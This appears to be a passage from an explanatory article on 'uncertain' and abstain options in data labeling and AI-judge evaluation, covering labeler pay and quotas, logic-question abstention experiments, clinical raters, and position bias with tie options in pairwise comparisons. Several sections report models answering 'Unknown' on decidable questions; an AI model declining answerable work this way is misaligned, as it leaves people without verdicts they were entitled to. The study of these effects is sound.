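Under either rule, a labeler who skips every question still earns more than one who guesses on every question. Labelers can therefore earn a fairly good reward for doing no work if a scheme has only a few check questions.

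Shah and Zhou tested their rule in nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each task, 35 workers saw an ordinary form and earned a fixed amount per correct answer, 35 could skip questions under the new rule, and 35 could also state how confident they were. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they answered, at a similar or lower cost.

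Skipping hard questions would lower that error rate anyway, so for the five multiple-choice tasks the researchers also measured errors after combining the answers of 3 to 11 workers by majority vote. The skip option usually reduced these errors too, often by half or more.

Skipping can improve a majority vote because labelers who guess can outvote someone who knows the answer. Suppose one of three labelers has a 95% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and the other two guess. The majority is right 72.5% of the time, but if the guessers skip, the remaining vote is right 95% of the time. Skipping can also lose useful information. Three independent labelers who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 65% of the time, but they produce no label if they all skip.

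The experiment changed the payment rule and the form together, so we can't tell how much the skip option would have achieved on its own. Workers on Mechanical Turk also choose their own tasks, so the groups may have differed from the start. Workers who see a rule for a few minutes may not work out the best response to it. *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers* (2019) models workers who don't respond to the rule fully rationally. These workers may skip at a different confidence level than the designer intended.

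The bonus rule also requires questions with one right answer. If a toxicity guideline has two reasonable readings, labelers whose reading differs from the official one would lose their entire bonus on a check question. Labelers would then skip such items because they couldn't predict the official answer, even if they had no doubt about their own.

### Pay, quotas and agreement checks

The way labelers are paid can lead them to choose "uncertain" too often or too rarely. Suppose that each completed item pays 10 cents, a verdict takes a minute, and ticking "uncertain" straight away takes ten seconds. Giving verdicts earns $6 an hour, while ticking "uncertain" every time earns $36. If "uncertain" pays nothing, a labeler who has spent a minute on a hard item loses the fee by admitting doubt. Paying the same for every answer and asking for a reason reduces both problems but doesn't remove them.

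Quotas have similar effects. A target for items per hour favors whichever answer is fastest. If labelers may answer "uncertain" on at most 10% of items but 15% are truly doubtful, they have to guess on the other 5%. They are likely to guess more near the end of a batch, when they have used up their allowance, so the order of the items can affect the verdicts.

Agreement checks discourage labelers from choosing "uncertain", even when nobody intends them to. Suppose a labeler earns a better rating for matching colleagues, and expects 50% of them to flag an item, 30% to pass it and 20% to choose "uncertain". Flagging the item gives the labeler the best chance of a good rating, whatever they think of it. Agreement will then look higher than it is, and the data won't show which items labelers doubted.

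The tweet study shows how such a check can underrate a good worker. Labeler 1 gave the same response as the other four people 71% of the time on average, compared with 72% for labeler 3. Ranking by agreement would therefore put labeler 3 slightly ahead, even though labeler 3 gave 73 wrong answers and labeler 1 gave 22. The check should measure agreement only on answers other than "uncertain" and report the "uncertain" rate separately.

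Workers may also avoid the "uncertain" option because they fear having their work rejected. Shah and Zhou accepted only workers whose previous employers had approved at least 95% of their work. When jobs require a good approval record, a worker who suspects that an employer will treat "I don't know" as unfinished work has a reason to guess. Instructions can address this by stating that "uncertain" is an acceptable answer and won't reduce anyone's pay or rating.

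### Signs of overuse

A labeler's rate of "uncertain" answers is the easiest sign to check, if everyone gets a random selection of items. If the usual rate is 18%, a typical labeler given 100 items would choose "uncertain" on about 10 to 26 of them, allowing for chance. Someone who chooses it 30 times is worth checking, but might just be careful, like labeler 1.

Which items a labeler marks "uncertain" is more informative than how many. Someone who really is in doubt should mostly be unsure where others hesitate or disagree. "Uncertain" answers are suspicious if they fall on items that everyone else found easy, or if they become more common as a session goes on.

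The time a labeler takes can also help show whether an "uncertain" answer reflects real doubt. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) analyzed 2,100 scoring decisions about conversations, each made by three annotators. All three agreed on 90% of them, and the split decisions took nearly a standard deviation longer. The typical decision took about four seconds, but individual annotators' medians ranged from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds, so a manager should compare each labeler's times with that person's usual pace. Very fast "uncertain" answers suggest that a labeler is skipping the work, unless the problem is obvious at a glance, such as a missing document.

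How labelers read can also help show whether an "uncertain" label is believable. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who went back and forth between two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others, which the researchers interpreted as indecision, although rereading in general was associated with more agreement. An "uncertain" label is therefore more believable from a labeler who switched between the responses several times than from one who never opened the second response.

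The most direct way to check whether "uncertain" answers reflect real doubt is to pick some whose correct labels the manager knows and ask the labeler to answer yes or no. If the labeler gets about half of them right, the doubt was real. If the labeler gets 85% right, they could have decided most of them and were probably saving effort or being too cautious. The follow-up should cover a random sample of everyone's "uncertain" answers, because if it is used only on labelers who choose the option too often, they will start guessing to avoid the follow-up.

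## AI judges that grade one output at a time

An AI judge doesn't get tired or earn a fee for each item, so it lacks most of a human labeler's reasons to overuse or avoid "uncertain". But it can still misuse the option. The most detailed experiment on adding "Unknown" to a language model's choices tested question answering, not grading, and models chose "Unknown" for many questions that had definite answers. In studies of grading, the more common problem is that AI judges hardly ever use the option.

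### Adding "Unknown" to logic questions

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 1,000 logic questions. Each question listed some facts and a conclusion, and the model had to label the conclusion true or false. Half of the questions came from FLD, a computer-generated set with proofs of up to 20 steps, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language. The models answered the questions once with only those two options and once with "Unknown" as a third.

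| Questions | Model | Right, two options | Right, three options | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| FLD | GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| FLD | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| FOLIO | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| FOLIO | GPT-5.4-nano | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| FOLIO | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |
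| All | All | 79.4% | 59.5% | 34.5% |

Half of the conclusions were true and half were false, so "Unknown" was always the wrong answer. Adding it lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, but also reduced wrong "true" and "false" answers from 20.6% to 6.0% of the total. On net, "Unknown" replaced a quarter of the right answers and about 70% of the wrong ones. Accuracy on the questions that the models answered "true" or "false" rose from 79% to 91%.

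The same option hardly affected exam questions with four possible answers. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points, and no model chose "Unknown" on more than 7.4% of questions in any of the four sets. On LogiQA, a set of reasoning questions from Chinese civil-service exams, the models chose "Unknown" on just 4% to 7% of questions, even though they got only 51% to 73% right without the option. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain why the option mattered more for logic problems, and neither does the lettered format, since relabeling the logic answers as A, B and C made little difference. One possible reason is that "the facts don't settle it" is a normal answer to a logic problem, while an exam question nearly always lists a right answer.

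Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with the random words "Triangular" and "Cerulean". The share of answers going to the third option changed by at most 6.2 percentage points. Models wrote out the random word as the final answer in more than 95% of the responses in which they chose it, and one model's output described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The researchers concluded that the extra option triggers the effect, whatever its label.

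Their prompts support only the narrower conclusion that models can work out what an oddly named option is for. The instruction above the options still listed the possible answers as "true, false, or undetermined", so a model that had settled on "undetermined" had only one option to choose, whatever it was called. Testing whether a third option attracts answers when it has no meaning at all would also have required removing "undetermined" from the instruction.

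### Whether the models knew the answers

When Ling and colleagues went back to the questions that models had answered "Unknown" and made them choose "true" or "false", the models got about 66% right. Someone guessing would get 50%. If a share $\alpha$ of these questions were ones that the model could really answer, and it guessed evenly on the rest, then

$$0.66 = \alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha),$$

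which makes $\alpha$ about 32%. Across the six pairs of model and dataset, the estimate ranged from 5% to 67%.

The second attempt, however, came with a strong hint that "Unknown" had been wrong. The model could see its earlier answer, and the new message told it to pay more attention and that the question "can be reasoned out". The original two-option run is a cleaner comparison. If adding "Unknown" left the models' other answers unchanged, they had originally got about 58% of the abandoned questions right (19.9 of 34.5 percentage points). By the same formula, they knew the answers to only about 15% of the abandoned questions.

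Even that estimate assumes that models guess evenly. But when a model finds no proof of a conclusion and has only two options, it may use "false" to mean "doesn't follow from the facts". When "Unknown" is also an option, "false" means only that the facts rule the conclusion out. Jurors seem to have narrowed the meaning of "not guilty" in a similar way once "not proven" was available.

One of the paper's examples fits this explanation. The facts imply that Jack is human and that he is either a human or a phone, and the question is whether he is an iPhone. GPT-5.4-nano answered "false" when given two options and "uncertain" when given three. In the second case, it wrote that nothing makes Jack an iPhone, but it never took the further step of saying that a human can't also be a phone. The paper counts this as reasoning that had reached "false", but "uncertain" better matches what the model wrote.

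If models often behave this way, "Unknown" mainly replaces "false" answers. A model that answered "false" to every question it would otherwise mark "Unknown" would then be right more than half the time without knowing the answers. Ling and colleagues don't report separately how often models chose "Unknown" for true and false conclusions, so their results can't settle this. They also can't show whether the option is neutral between the two verdicts, which designers of grading schemes most need to know.

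The models' own explanations didn't help separate questions they found too hard from questions that were objectively unanswerable. When asked which applied, they chose "unanswerable" for 94.6% to 100% of their "Unknown" answers. The wording of the task partly explains this, because it had introduced the option as "undetermined given the facts". Still, a developer who asks a judge why it chose "uncertain" shouldn't take the reply as evidence that the item is unanswerable.

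"Unknown" did carry some information, since the models chose it 85.1% of the time on 600 further questions whose facts left the answer open. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for auditing medical reasoning in health records, defines two error rates. The *over-abstention rate* is the share of decidable items on which a system declines to decide, and the *over-commitment rate* is the share of undecidable items on which it gives a firm verdict. By these measures, the models in the logic experiment had an over-abstention rate of 34.5% and an over-commitment rate of 14.9%.

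### Evidence about the cause

Ling and colleagues argue that models often reason their way to the right answer but then give "Unknown" as their final answer. To test this, they had a separate language model read the written reasoning and record which answer it supported. This second model failed to find the right answer in 34.4% of the reasoning written with two options and 37.0% of that written with three. The reasoning therefore seemed to get only slightly worse with the third option, while the final answers got much worse.

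For the abandoned questions, however, the reasoning supported the right answer in 40.6% of cases and the opposite answer in 37.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show that a right answer can be recovered from every "Unknown".

They also looked inside Olmo-3-7B, an open model, with a *logit lens*. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and this method converts the state after each layer into a prediction of the next word, which shows at what depth an answer becomes likely. Offering "Unknown" raised its log-odds against the other two answers mainly in the last eight of 33 layers. The average rise there depended on how the model had been trained:

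| Version of the model | Rise in the log-odds of "Unknown" |
|---|---|
| Pretrained on text only | 4.7 |
| Then trained on example answers | 13.9 |
| Pretrained, then trained by reinforcement learning instead | 0.6 |

The researchers did not check whether "true" or "false" was ahead in the middle layers, so the probe can't show that a right answer was replaced. Any newly offered answer might also become more likely near the output. The difference between the versions is more informative, and suggests that training on example answers (*instruction tuning*) strengthens the tendency. The researchers' explanation is that "I don't know" looks the same in training whether a question is impossible or merely hard, so models learn to say it in both cases. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, also found that instruction tuning tended to make models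 less certain. But all their questions included "I don't know" as an option, so they could not measure the option's effect.

In the Gemma family, instruction tuning made the two smallest models choose "Unknown" more often. On FLD, for each percentage point of accuracy they gained, their rate of wrong "Unknown" answers rose by roughly 0.8 to 1.5 points. The difference largely disappeared in the two largest models, which have 26 and 31 billion parameters. Developers therefore have more reason to worry about wrong "Unknown" answers from a small judge than from a large one.

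Models chose "Unknown" more often on longer proofs, but the rate could exceed 20% even for proofs of one to three steps. When the researchers asked the abandoned questions three more times, 66% got "Unknown" every time, compared with the 8% expected if each answer were an independent draw. Changing the option's position changed the share of "Unknown" answers by at most 4.1 percentage points, and changing the randomness setting changed it by at most 7.4. Shuffling the options or averaging repeated runs would therefore not fix the problem.

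The exact figures may not apply to the public versions of the three commercial models. The team accessed the models through a partner company that runs them on its own hardware, and according to the paper, this makes their performance very different.

### From answering questions to grading

No model in the experiment graded anything, so applying these results to judges is an inference. However, a yes-or-no rubric looks a lot like a true/false question, because in both the model reads some text and decides whether a statement about it is true. For example, "The answer cites a source for every figure" is true or false of a given output, and checking it may take many steps. Developers also tend to use cheap models as judges, and the small models in the experiment were the most affected.

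But the effect nearly disappeared when the questions changed from logic problems to exam questions, so it might also change for grading. Many grading criteria have no agreed answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* gives the examples of whether an idea is "novel" and whether a job application is "strong", on which legitimate viewpoints differ. Answering "uncertain" on such a criterion may be reasonable, whereas every "Unknown" on the true and false conclusions was a mistake. A judge also often has a reference answer to compare with the output, so it has less to work out than in a 20-step proof.

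### Judges that almost never abstain

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared how nine AI judges and ten physicians graded answers to 3,800 fill-in-the-blank medical questions. Five AI models answered each question. The judges and physicians could see a reference answer and labeled each model's answer "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". Their guidelines were nearly identical and reserved "abstain" for raters who lacked the medical expertise to judge an answer confidently.

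| Rater | Abstained, easiest questions | Abstained, hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.68% | 13.74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.08% | 1.38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.86% | 3.62% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.26% | 7.50% |

The physicians abstained about five times as often on the hardest questions as on the easiest. Seven of the nine AI judges abstained on at most 0.51% of all answers. The two that agreed best with the physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained, although on a core set of 200 questions they disagreed with the physicians' consensus on 12% and about 16% of answers, respectively. Only the two smallest judges abstained regularly. They were also the least accurate, but one of them, Qwen3-4B, abstained slightly less often on hard questions than on easy ones, so its abstentions were a poor guide to difficulty.

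Part of the gap may come from the definition. A pediatrician may lack the expertise to judge a question about neurology, but a language model has no specialty and may never regard itself as unqualified. The judges also ran at their lowest available reasoning settings, which may have limited their ability to notice doubt. The physicians varied widely, with the middle half abstaining on between 7% and 41% of the hardest ratings. The study did not test whether raters abstained on answers they would otherwise have misgraded, so the physicians' higher rate doesn't prove that they abstained at the right times.

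*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied Jev, a judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no reasoning. When ordinary language-model judges graded the items on which Jev had made its most confident errors, 96% of their verdicts repeated the same mistake, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. A second judge may therefore miss the first one's confident errors, so agreement between judges is a weak substitute for a judge that reports uncertainty.

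Judges also take a side too readily when the evidence conflicts. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes judges that checked factual claims and could answer "insufficient" or "conflicting" instead of taking a side. They mostly distinguished the two, answering "insufficient" on 69% of cases with insufficient evidence and "conflicting" on 77% of cases with conflicting evidence, but they took a side at similar rates on both. A judge can be confident in one side even when the evidence conflicts, so a rule that flags only low-confidence answers will miss these cases.

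### Adding a third verdict to a judge's prompt

The German study didn't compare the same judge with and without the "abstain" option, so it can't show which verdicts the option replaced. Direct comparisons are rare. The closest is in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), which tests an AI verifier that sees a "window" of an agent's work and accepts or rejects a step before the agent carries it out. The researchers first offered only "accept" and "reject", then added "defer" for steps where the available evidence didn't justify either verdict. They left the rest of the prompt essentially unchanged.

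In the two-verdict version, the verifier had to give a reason code with its verdict. In one set of retail tasks with longer windows, it wrongly rejected 29 acceptable windows. For 14 of these, it gave a code for needing another observation or for evidence that did not support the step. Nearly half of the false alarms may therefore have been doubts recorded as adverse verdicts. Developers whose judges already give reasons can make the same count on old data to estimate roughly how many adverse verdicts an "uncertain" option would replace before they add it.

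With "defer" available, longer windows made the verifier defer more in the retail tasks but did not make it better at telling good steps from bad ones. In a second set of tasks, it deferred on 17.5% to 29% of the acceptable windows that covered at least two steps. The clinical judges, which were also language models, abstained far less often. The definitions probably contributed to this difference, because "defer" covered missing evidence, which a model can look for in the text, while "abstain" in the clinical study covered missing expertise.

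Anthropic's guide also advises letting a judge return "Unknown" when it lacks information, but cites no experiment to support this. It separately warns against one-sided tests, because a team that checks only whether an agent searches the web when it should may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. Similarly, a judge that always answers "Unknown" would score well on a test made up only of undecidable items.

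### Half marks and skipped criteria

The software must convert an "uncertain" verdict into a score. CVS Health's three-way template, the default in the company's library, scores "uncertain" as 0.5, halfway between "incorrect" and "correct". The template follows a 2023 method by Chen and Mueller.

Counting each "uncertain" answer as half a point gives the right average only if half of those answers are correct. Suppose a judge labels 70 answers "correct", 10 "incorrect" and 20 "uncertain", and all of its "correct" and "incorrect" labels are right. The average score is 0.80. If 16 of the 20 uncertain answers are correct, the model's true accuracy is 86%, and if only 4 are, it is 74%. A developer can check a sample of the uncertain answers and replace 0.5 with the share that are correct.

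The middle label, "uncertain", can also mean either that the judge couldn't determine whether an answer is right or that the answer is partly right. Averaging a panel's scores adds a third possibility, since one "correct" and one "incorrect" also average 0.5. Developers should therefore keep the labels as well as the scores.

*Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with rubrics, takes a different approach by default. It skips any criterion that the judge can't assess and divides by the number that remain. It can also give half credit. If an output meets six of ten equally weighted criteria, fails two, and the judge can't assess the other two, the choice of rule changes the score:

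| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the criterion | 6 / 8 | 75% |
| Give half credit | 7 / 10 | 70% |
| Count as failed | 6 / 10 | 60% |

An output can pass a 70% threshold under the first two rules and fail under the third, with identical verdicts from the judge.

### Earlier comparisons with survey respondents

Before researchers studied AI judges, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models react to survey options as people do. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, they tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 era. They added "don't know" to 126 opinion questions that had a middle answer, and in a separate test removed the middle answer. Each model answered every version 50 times. They expected adding "don't know" to draw responses away from the middle answer, and removing the middle answer to shift responses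 to the moderate answers on either side.

No model matched the human pattern on all five effects tested, which also included option order and wording changes. Every model also changed its answers significantly in response to typos, which people tend to ignore. In seven of the nine models, a model's uncertainty about a question didn't predict how much its answers shifted, whereas people with firm opinions shift less.

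The study compared the models with general patterns from earlier research on people, and didn't put the same altered questions to people. Those patterns don't always hold. In the British survey on the European Commission, for example, adding "don't know" left the middle answer unchanged. The study is therefore better evidence that those models were unstable than that they differed from people in a particular way.

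Later work found that some of the instability came from how researchers read the answers. Researchers often look only at the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and so on as the model's first word. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, added the options "I don't know", "refuse" and "no correct answer" to exam questions for four small models. In the Llama 2 and Gemma models, the answer read from the first word changed on up to nearly 70% of questions, but the written answer changed much less often. In Mistral, both changed on about a quarter of questions. A developer who reads verdicts from probabilities could therefore measure a large pull toward the "uncertain" option that wouldn't appear in the written verdicts.

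### A check for a rubric with an "uncertain" option

The published results range from judges that never abstain to models that give up on two-thirds of the questions in a set, so a developer can't assume what a particular judge will do. A test on a few hundred outputs can show it. The set should include outputs that plainly break the rule, outputs that plainly don't, and outputs that nobody could judge from the information supplied. The judge then grades each of them in separate requests, under four forms:

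| Form | Third answer | Explanation in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Pick the closer verdict |
| B | "Uncertain" | Use it if the rule and the output don't settle the matter |
| C | "Cerulean" | Same as form B |
| D | "Cerulean" | None; the word just appears in the list of answers |

Comparing forms A and B shows the draw. With 400 outputs, the (invented) results might be:

| Known status | "Violates", A | "Fine", A | "Violates", B | "Fine", B | "Uncertain", B |
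|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 violations | 120 | 30 | 102 | 18 | 30 |
| 150 acceptable | 24 | 126 | 12 | 108 | 30 |
| 100 undecidable | 40 | 60 | 15 | 25 | 60 |

"Violates" verdicts fell from 184 to 129 when the judge was given an "uncertain" option. Of the 55 that disappeared, 18 were correct, 12 were false alarms and 25 were on undecidable outputs, which nobody could judge. The total alone would not show whether the option mostly removed mistakes or mostly hid real violations. The judge answered "uncertain" on 60 of the 300 decidable outputs, an over-abstention rate of 20%, and gave a definite verdict on 40 of the 100 undecidable ones, an over-commitment rate of 40%.

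The form A verdicts also show whether the judge could have decided the 60 decidable outputs that it called "uncertain". If no other verdicts changed, the judge got 36 of these right on form A, or 60%, which isn't much better than guessing. This comparison avoids the hint in the logic experiment's second attempt, because form A is a fresh request that doesn't mention an earlier answer. A second run of form A shows how many verdicts change by chance.

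Forms C and D test what the judge is responding to. Suppose that they give these counts for the third answer:

| Known status | B, "uncertain" | C, "Cerulean" explained | D, "Cerulean" unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 violations | 30 | 28 | 4 |
| 150 acceptable | 30 | 31 | 3 |
| 100 undecidable | 60 | 58 | 10 |

Here, the judge is following the explanation and the label has little effect, so the developer can change how often it answers "uncertain" by rewriting the explanation. If form D had instead produced about the same counts as form B, the judge would have been inferring the purpose of the extra answer, and its own interpretation of "uncertain" might be overriding the explanation in the prompt. If the judge had answered "Cerulean" in form D for a similar share of all three groups, say 20% of each, it would have been choosing the extra answer without regard to the output. Its "uncertain"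 verdicts in form B would then need checking against known cases before anyone relied on them.

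## AI judges that compare two outputs

When an AI judge compares two outputs, its verdict often depends on which one comes first. Many developers therefore ask for each comparison twice, with the outputs swapped the second time. Swapping can't change which output is better, so if the verdict changes, the judge was wrong at least once. This *order disagreement* is easy to measure because it requires no human labels.

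A judge that must pick a winner chooses either the same output both times or the same position both times. A tie option such as "Equal" makes four results possible:

| Verdicts in the two orders | Result |
|---|---|
| Same output both times | Consistent winner |
| Same position both times | Reversal |
| "Equal" once, a winner once | Partial disagreement |
| "Equal" both times | Consistent tie |

Reversals and partial disagreements both count as order disagreement.

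### How position decides close comparisons

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six AI models compare school texts that teachers had rated for how easy they were to understand. GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text in both orders for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the teachers' ratings, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. In 97% of the cases where its verdict changed with the order, it picked whichever text came first. Random guessing would have favored each position about equally, so on close pairs the forced verdict often depended on position. When the same model compared student essays, though, almost all of its inconsistent verdicts favored the second text.

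If a judge's choice changes when two outputs are shown in the opposite order, that doesn't show the outputs are equally good. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, asked four small models which of two passages better answered a search query, using only pairs that people had graded differently. The models' choices changed with the order on 24% to 45% of pairs. This happened on nearly a third of the pairs in which one passage had the top grade and the other was irrelevant. In about three-quarters of the cases where the choice changed, the model gave its answer a probability above 95% in both orders.

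When a judge is asked twice about the same pair and its verdicts disagree, developers still have to record a result. Yu and colleagues counted these pairs as ties. Asking twice can thus create a middle category even when the judge has no tie option, much as averaging did in HelpSteer3-Preference. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) lets the judge answer "no preference" but picks a winner at random if the judge's two verdicts disagree.

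### Adding "Equal" to comparisons of news summaries

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a tie option reduces order disagreement. Four AI models summarized 200 recent science articles from *The Guardian*. Judges tended to prefer longer summaries, so the researchers had the models revise each summary until it was about a tenth as long as the article. This cut the longer summary's share of wins from 74% to 57%.

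Four AI judges then compared every pair of summaries of the same article in both orders, for a total of 1,200 pairs per judge. Each judge did this once with the article before the summaries and once with it after them, giving eight combinations of judge and layout. Under a forced choice, 24% to 53% of verdicts reversed when the summaries swapped places. In seven of the eight combinations, the judge favored the summary next to the article. For example, with the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. With the article last, those figures were 7% and 26%.

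The researchers then repeated the comparisons with an "Equal" option:

| Judge | Article | Reversals, forced choice | Reversals, with "Equal" | Partial disagreements | Total, with "Equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | First | 28.0% | 24.0% | 13.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Last | 45.9% | 42.1% | 0.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | First | 27.1% | 12.8% | 26.4% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Last | 48.6% | 32.3% | 24.8% | 57.2% |
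| GPT-OSS-120b | First | 25.2% | 14.3% | 24.2% | 38.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Last | 23.7% | 18.1% | 13.3% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | 53.2% | 69.8% | 0.1% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Last | 32.7% | 30.8% | 0.0% | 30.8% |

Reversals fell in seven of the eight settings, but total disagreement between the two orders rose in six because the judges often answered "Equal" in only one order. Whether this makes a judge worse depends on how serious these partial disagreements are. If each counts as half a reversal, disagreement rises in four settings and falls in the other four.

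Some of the changes may also be noise. When Zarei and colleagues sent the same prompts again, the two judges that reason before answering changed 11% to 15% of their verdicts. The team estimates that only three of the eight changes in reversals are large enough to interpret: both decreases for GPT-5-mini and the increase for DeepSeek.

With the article first, GPT-5-mini named the same winner in both orders on 73% of pairs when it had to pick one and on 48% when it could answer "Equal". On net, the "Equal" option removed about a third of these consistent verdicts and about half of the reversals, where the winner changed with the order.

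The pairs that judges called equal in both presentation orders were somewhat more alike than the pairs where they picked a winner, so the judges weren't using "Equal" at random. But a single "Equal" was weak evidence of a real tie. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b answered "Equal" at least once on 1,643 pairs, but did so in both orders on only 404. On the other three-quarters, they picked a winner in one of the two orders.

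### How an unused option can change verdicts

DeepSeek almost never answered "Equal", yet when the option was available and the article came first, the share of its verdicts that reversed when the summaries were swapped rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. The share that favored the first summary rose from 75.6% to 84.5%. If position had no influence, that share would be 50%, because every winner would appear first in one order and second in the other. With the article last, GPT-4o-mini's share changed even more when the option was available, from 37.2% to 59.5%, although it answered "Equal" in only 0.5% of its verdicts.

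Chance is unlikely to explain the change in DeepSeek's reversal rate. If its verdicts had changed at random between the two runs, the rate would have moved toward 50%, but it moved further away. When the researchers later repeated identical prompts with the article last, only about 4% of its verdicts changed.

However, the two prompts differed in more than the added option. The forced-choice prompt required the judge to pick a summary, and to pick the one it marginally preferred if the two seemed very close. The other prompt left out both instructions, which could have changed how the judge handled close pairs even though it never chose the added option.

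An evaluator who counted only "Equal" verdicts would have concluded that the new form had no effect on DeepSeek. Comparing totals for each summarizer could also hide the change, because each summarizer's work appears equally often in both positions. To detect the change, the evaluator also has to count verdicts by position.

### Judging one criterion at a time

Zarei and colleagues also had the judges compare the summaries separately on consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. In some runs, the judge first wrote notes on each summary by itself, without naming a winner, and then used those notes to compare the two. The researchers call this step *reflection*. Averaging their results over the eight settings gives these rates of order disagreement:

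| What the judge does | Forced choice | With "Equal" |
|---|---|---|
| Compares overall quality | 36% | 43% |
| Compares each criterion | 49% | 39% |
| Writes notes, then compares each criterion | 43% | 22% |

When judges compared outputs one criterion at a time, combining notes with the "Equal" option gave the lowest disagreement in all eight settings, 44% to 65% lower than using neither. This comparison makes the combination look better than it otherwise would, because splitting the question into criteria had itself raised disagreement in most settings. Compared with the ordinary forced choice about overall quality, the combination lowered disagreement by 21% to 66% in seven settings, but raised it from 28% to 36% for GPT-4o-mini with the article first.

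Part of the improvement may come from reusing the same notes in both orders, which gives the judge less chance to read the summaries differently the second time. Much of the improvement comes from judges answering "Equal" in both orders. With notes and an "Equal" option, judges did this in 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. With notes but no "Equal" option, they picked the same winner in both orders in 37% to 73%. Order disagreement, like accuracy, therefore means little without coverage, which here is the share of pairs with the same winner in both orders.

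Judges differed in how much they still followed position on pairs with no "Equal" verdict. When the two outputs were swapped, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS-120b reversed their choice on 7% to 21% of these pairs. GPT-4o-mini reversed on 42% to 51%, about the rate expected from choosing at random.

The median disagreement was 43% on informativeness and 4% on fluency. Judges had a real choice to make on informativeness because two summaries of equal length can include different facts. On fluency, they mostly answered "Equal" in both orders.

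The study had no human labels, so it measured how consistent the judges were, not whether people would agree with them. People might prefer one summary in many of the pairs that the judges consistently called equal.

### A "neither" option compared with order-swapping

A small test in January 2025 compared an AI judge with human labels on furniture searches. A developer gave a language model 1,000 pairs of product names and asked which product was more relevant to a search such as "leather chairs". The right answer was the product that human raters had already scored higher.

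The developer tried a forced choice and a version with a "Neither" option, each with and without swapping the order of the products. With swapping, a verdict counted only if the model chose the same product in both orders.

| Method | Pairs decided | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 1,000 | 751 | 249 | 75% |
| "Neither" offered | 171 | 146 | 25 | 85% |
| Forced choice, both orders | 658 | 579 | 79 | 88% |
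| "Neither" offered, both orders | 119 | 108 | 11 | 91% |

Swapping the order gave about the same accuracy as "Neither" but decided almost four times as many pairs. The pattern was similar when the model saw the product's category or description instead of its name. "Neither" decided 10% to 18% of pairs, compared with 58% to 73% for swapping.

Swapping did better because it removed only guesses. When a model picks the same position in both orders, one verdict is right and the other is wrong, so a single verdict on such a pair is right half the time on average. This matches the totals, where about 172 of the 342 forced verdicts that swapping removed had been right. By contrast, if the "Neither" option left the other verdicts unchanged, the forced choice had been right on about 605 (73%) of the 829 pairs marked "Neither".

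The result may come from the prompt's other instructions rather than the "Neither" option. The prompt told the judge to treat neither product as more relevant without "compelling evidence", and to name one only if it was confident. In the two-cutoff model, both instructions move the cutoffs far apart, so the judge would skip most pairs whatever the third answer was called. Separating the two effects would take another run that offered "Neither" without asking for confidence or strong evidence. Swapping also doubles the number of requests.

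### Pairs with tied scores

A developer can also have the judge score each output separately and count equal scores as a tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared this method with asking the judge to compare the two outputs directly, using 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses. Scoring them separately, GPT-5 could give any whole number from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 59.8% of pairs. When it saw both responses together and could answer "A", "B" or "TIE", it called only 3.9% of pairs ties.

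GPT-5 gave equal scores to both responses in 3,662 pairs where the dataset's reference scores favored one. When it compared the responses directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, and 78.5% of those picks were correct. Accuracy rose from 66% for pairs with similar reference scores to 94% for pairs whose scores were far apart. GPT-5 could therefore often detect differences that its separate scores did not reflect. A developer who needs to choose between two outputs may do better to ask for a direct comparison than to treat equal scores as a sign of doubt.

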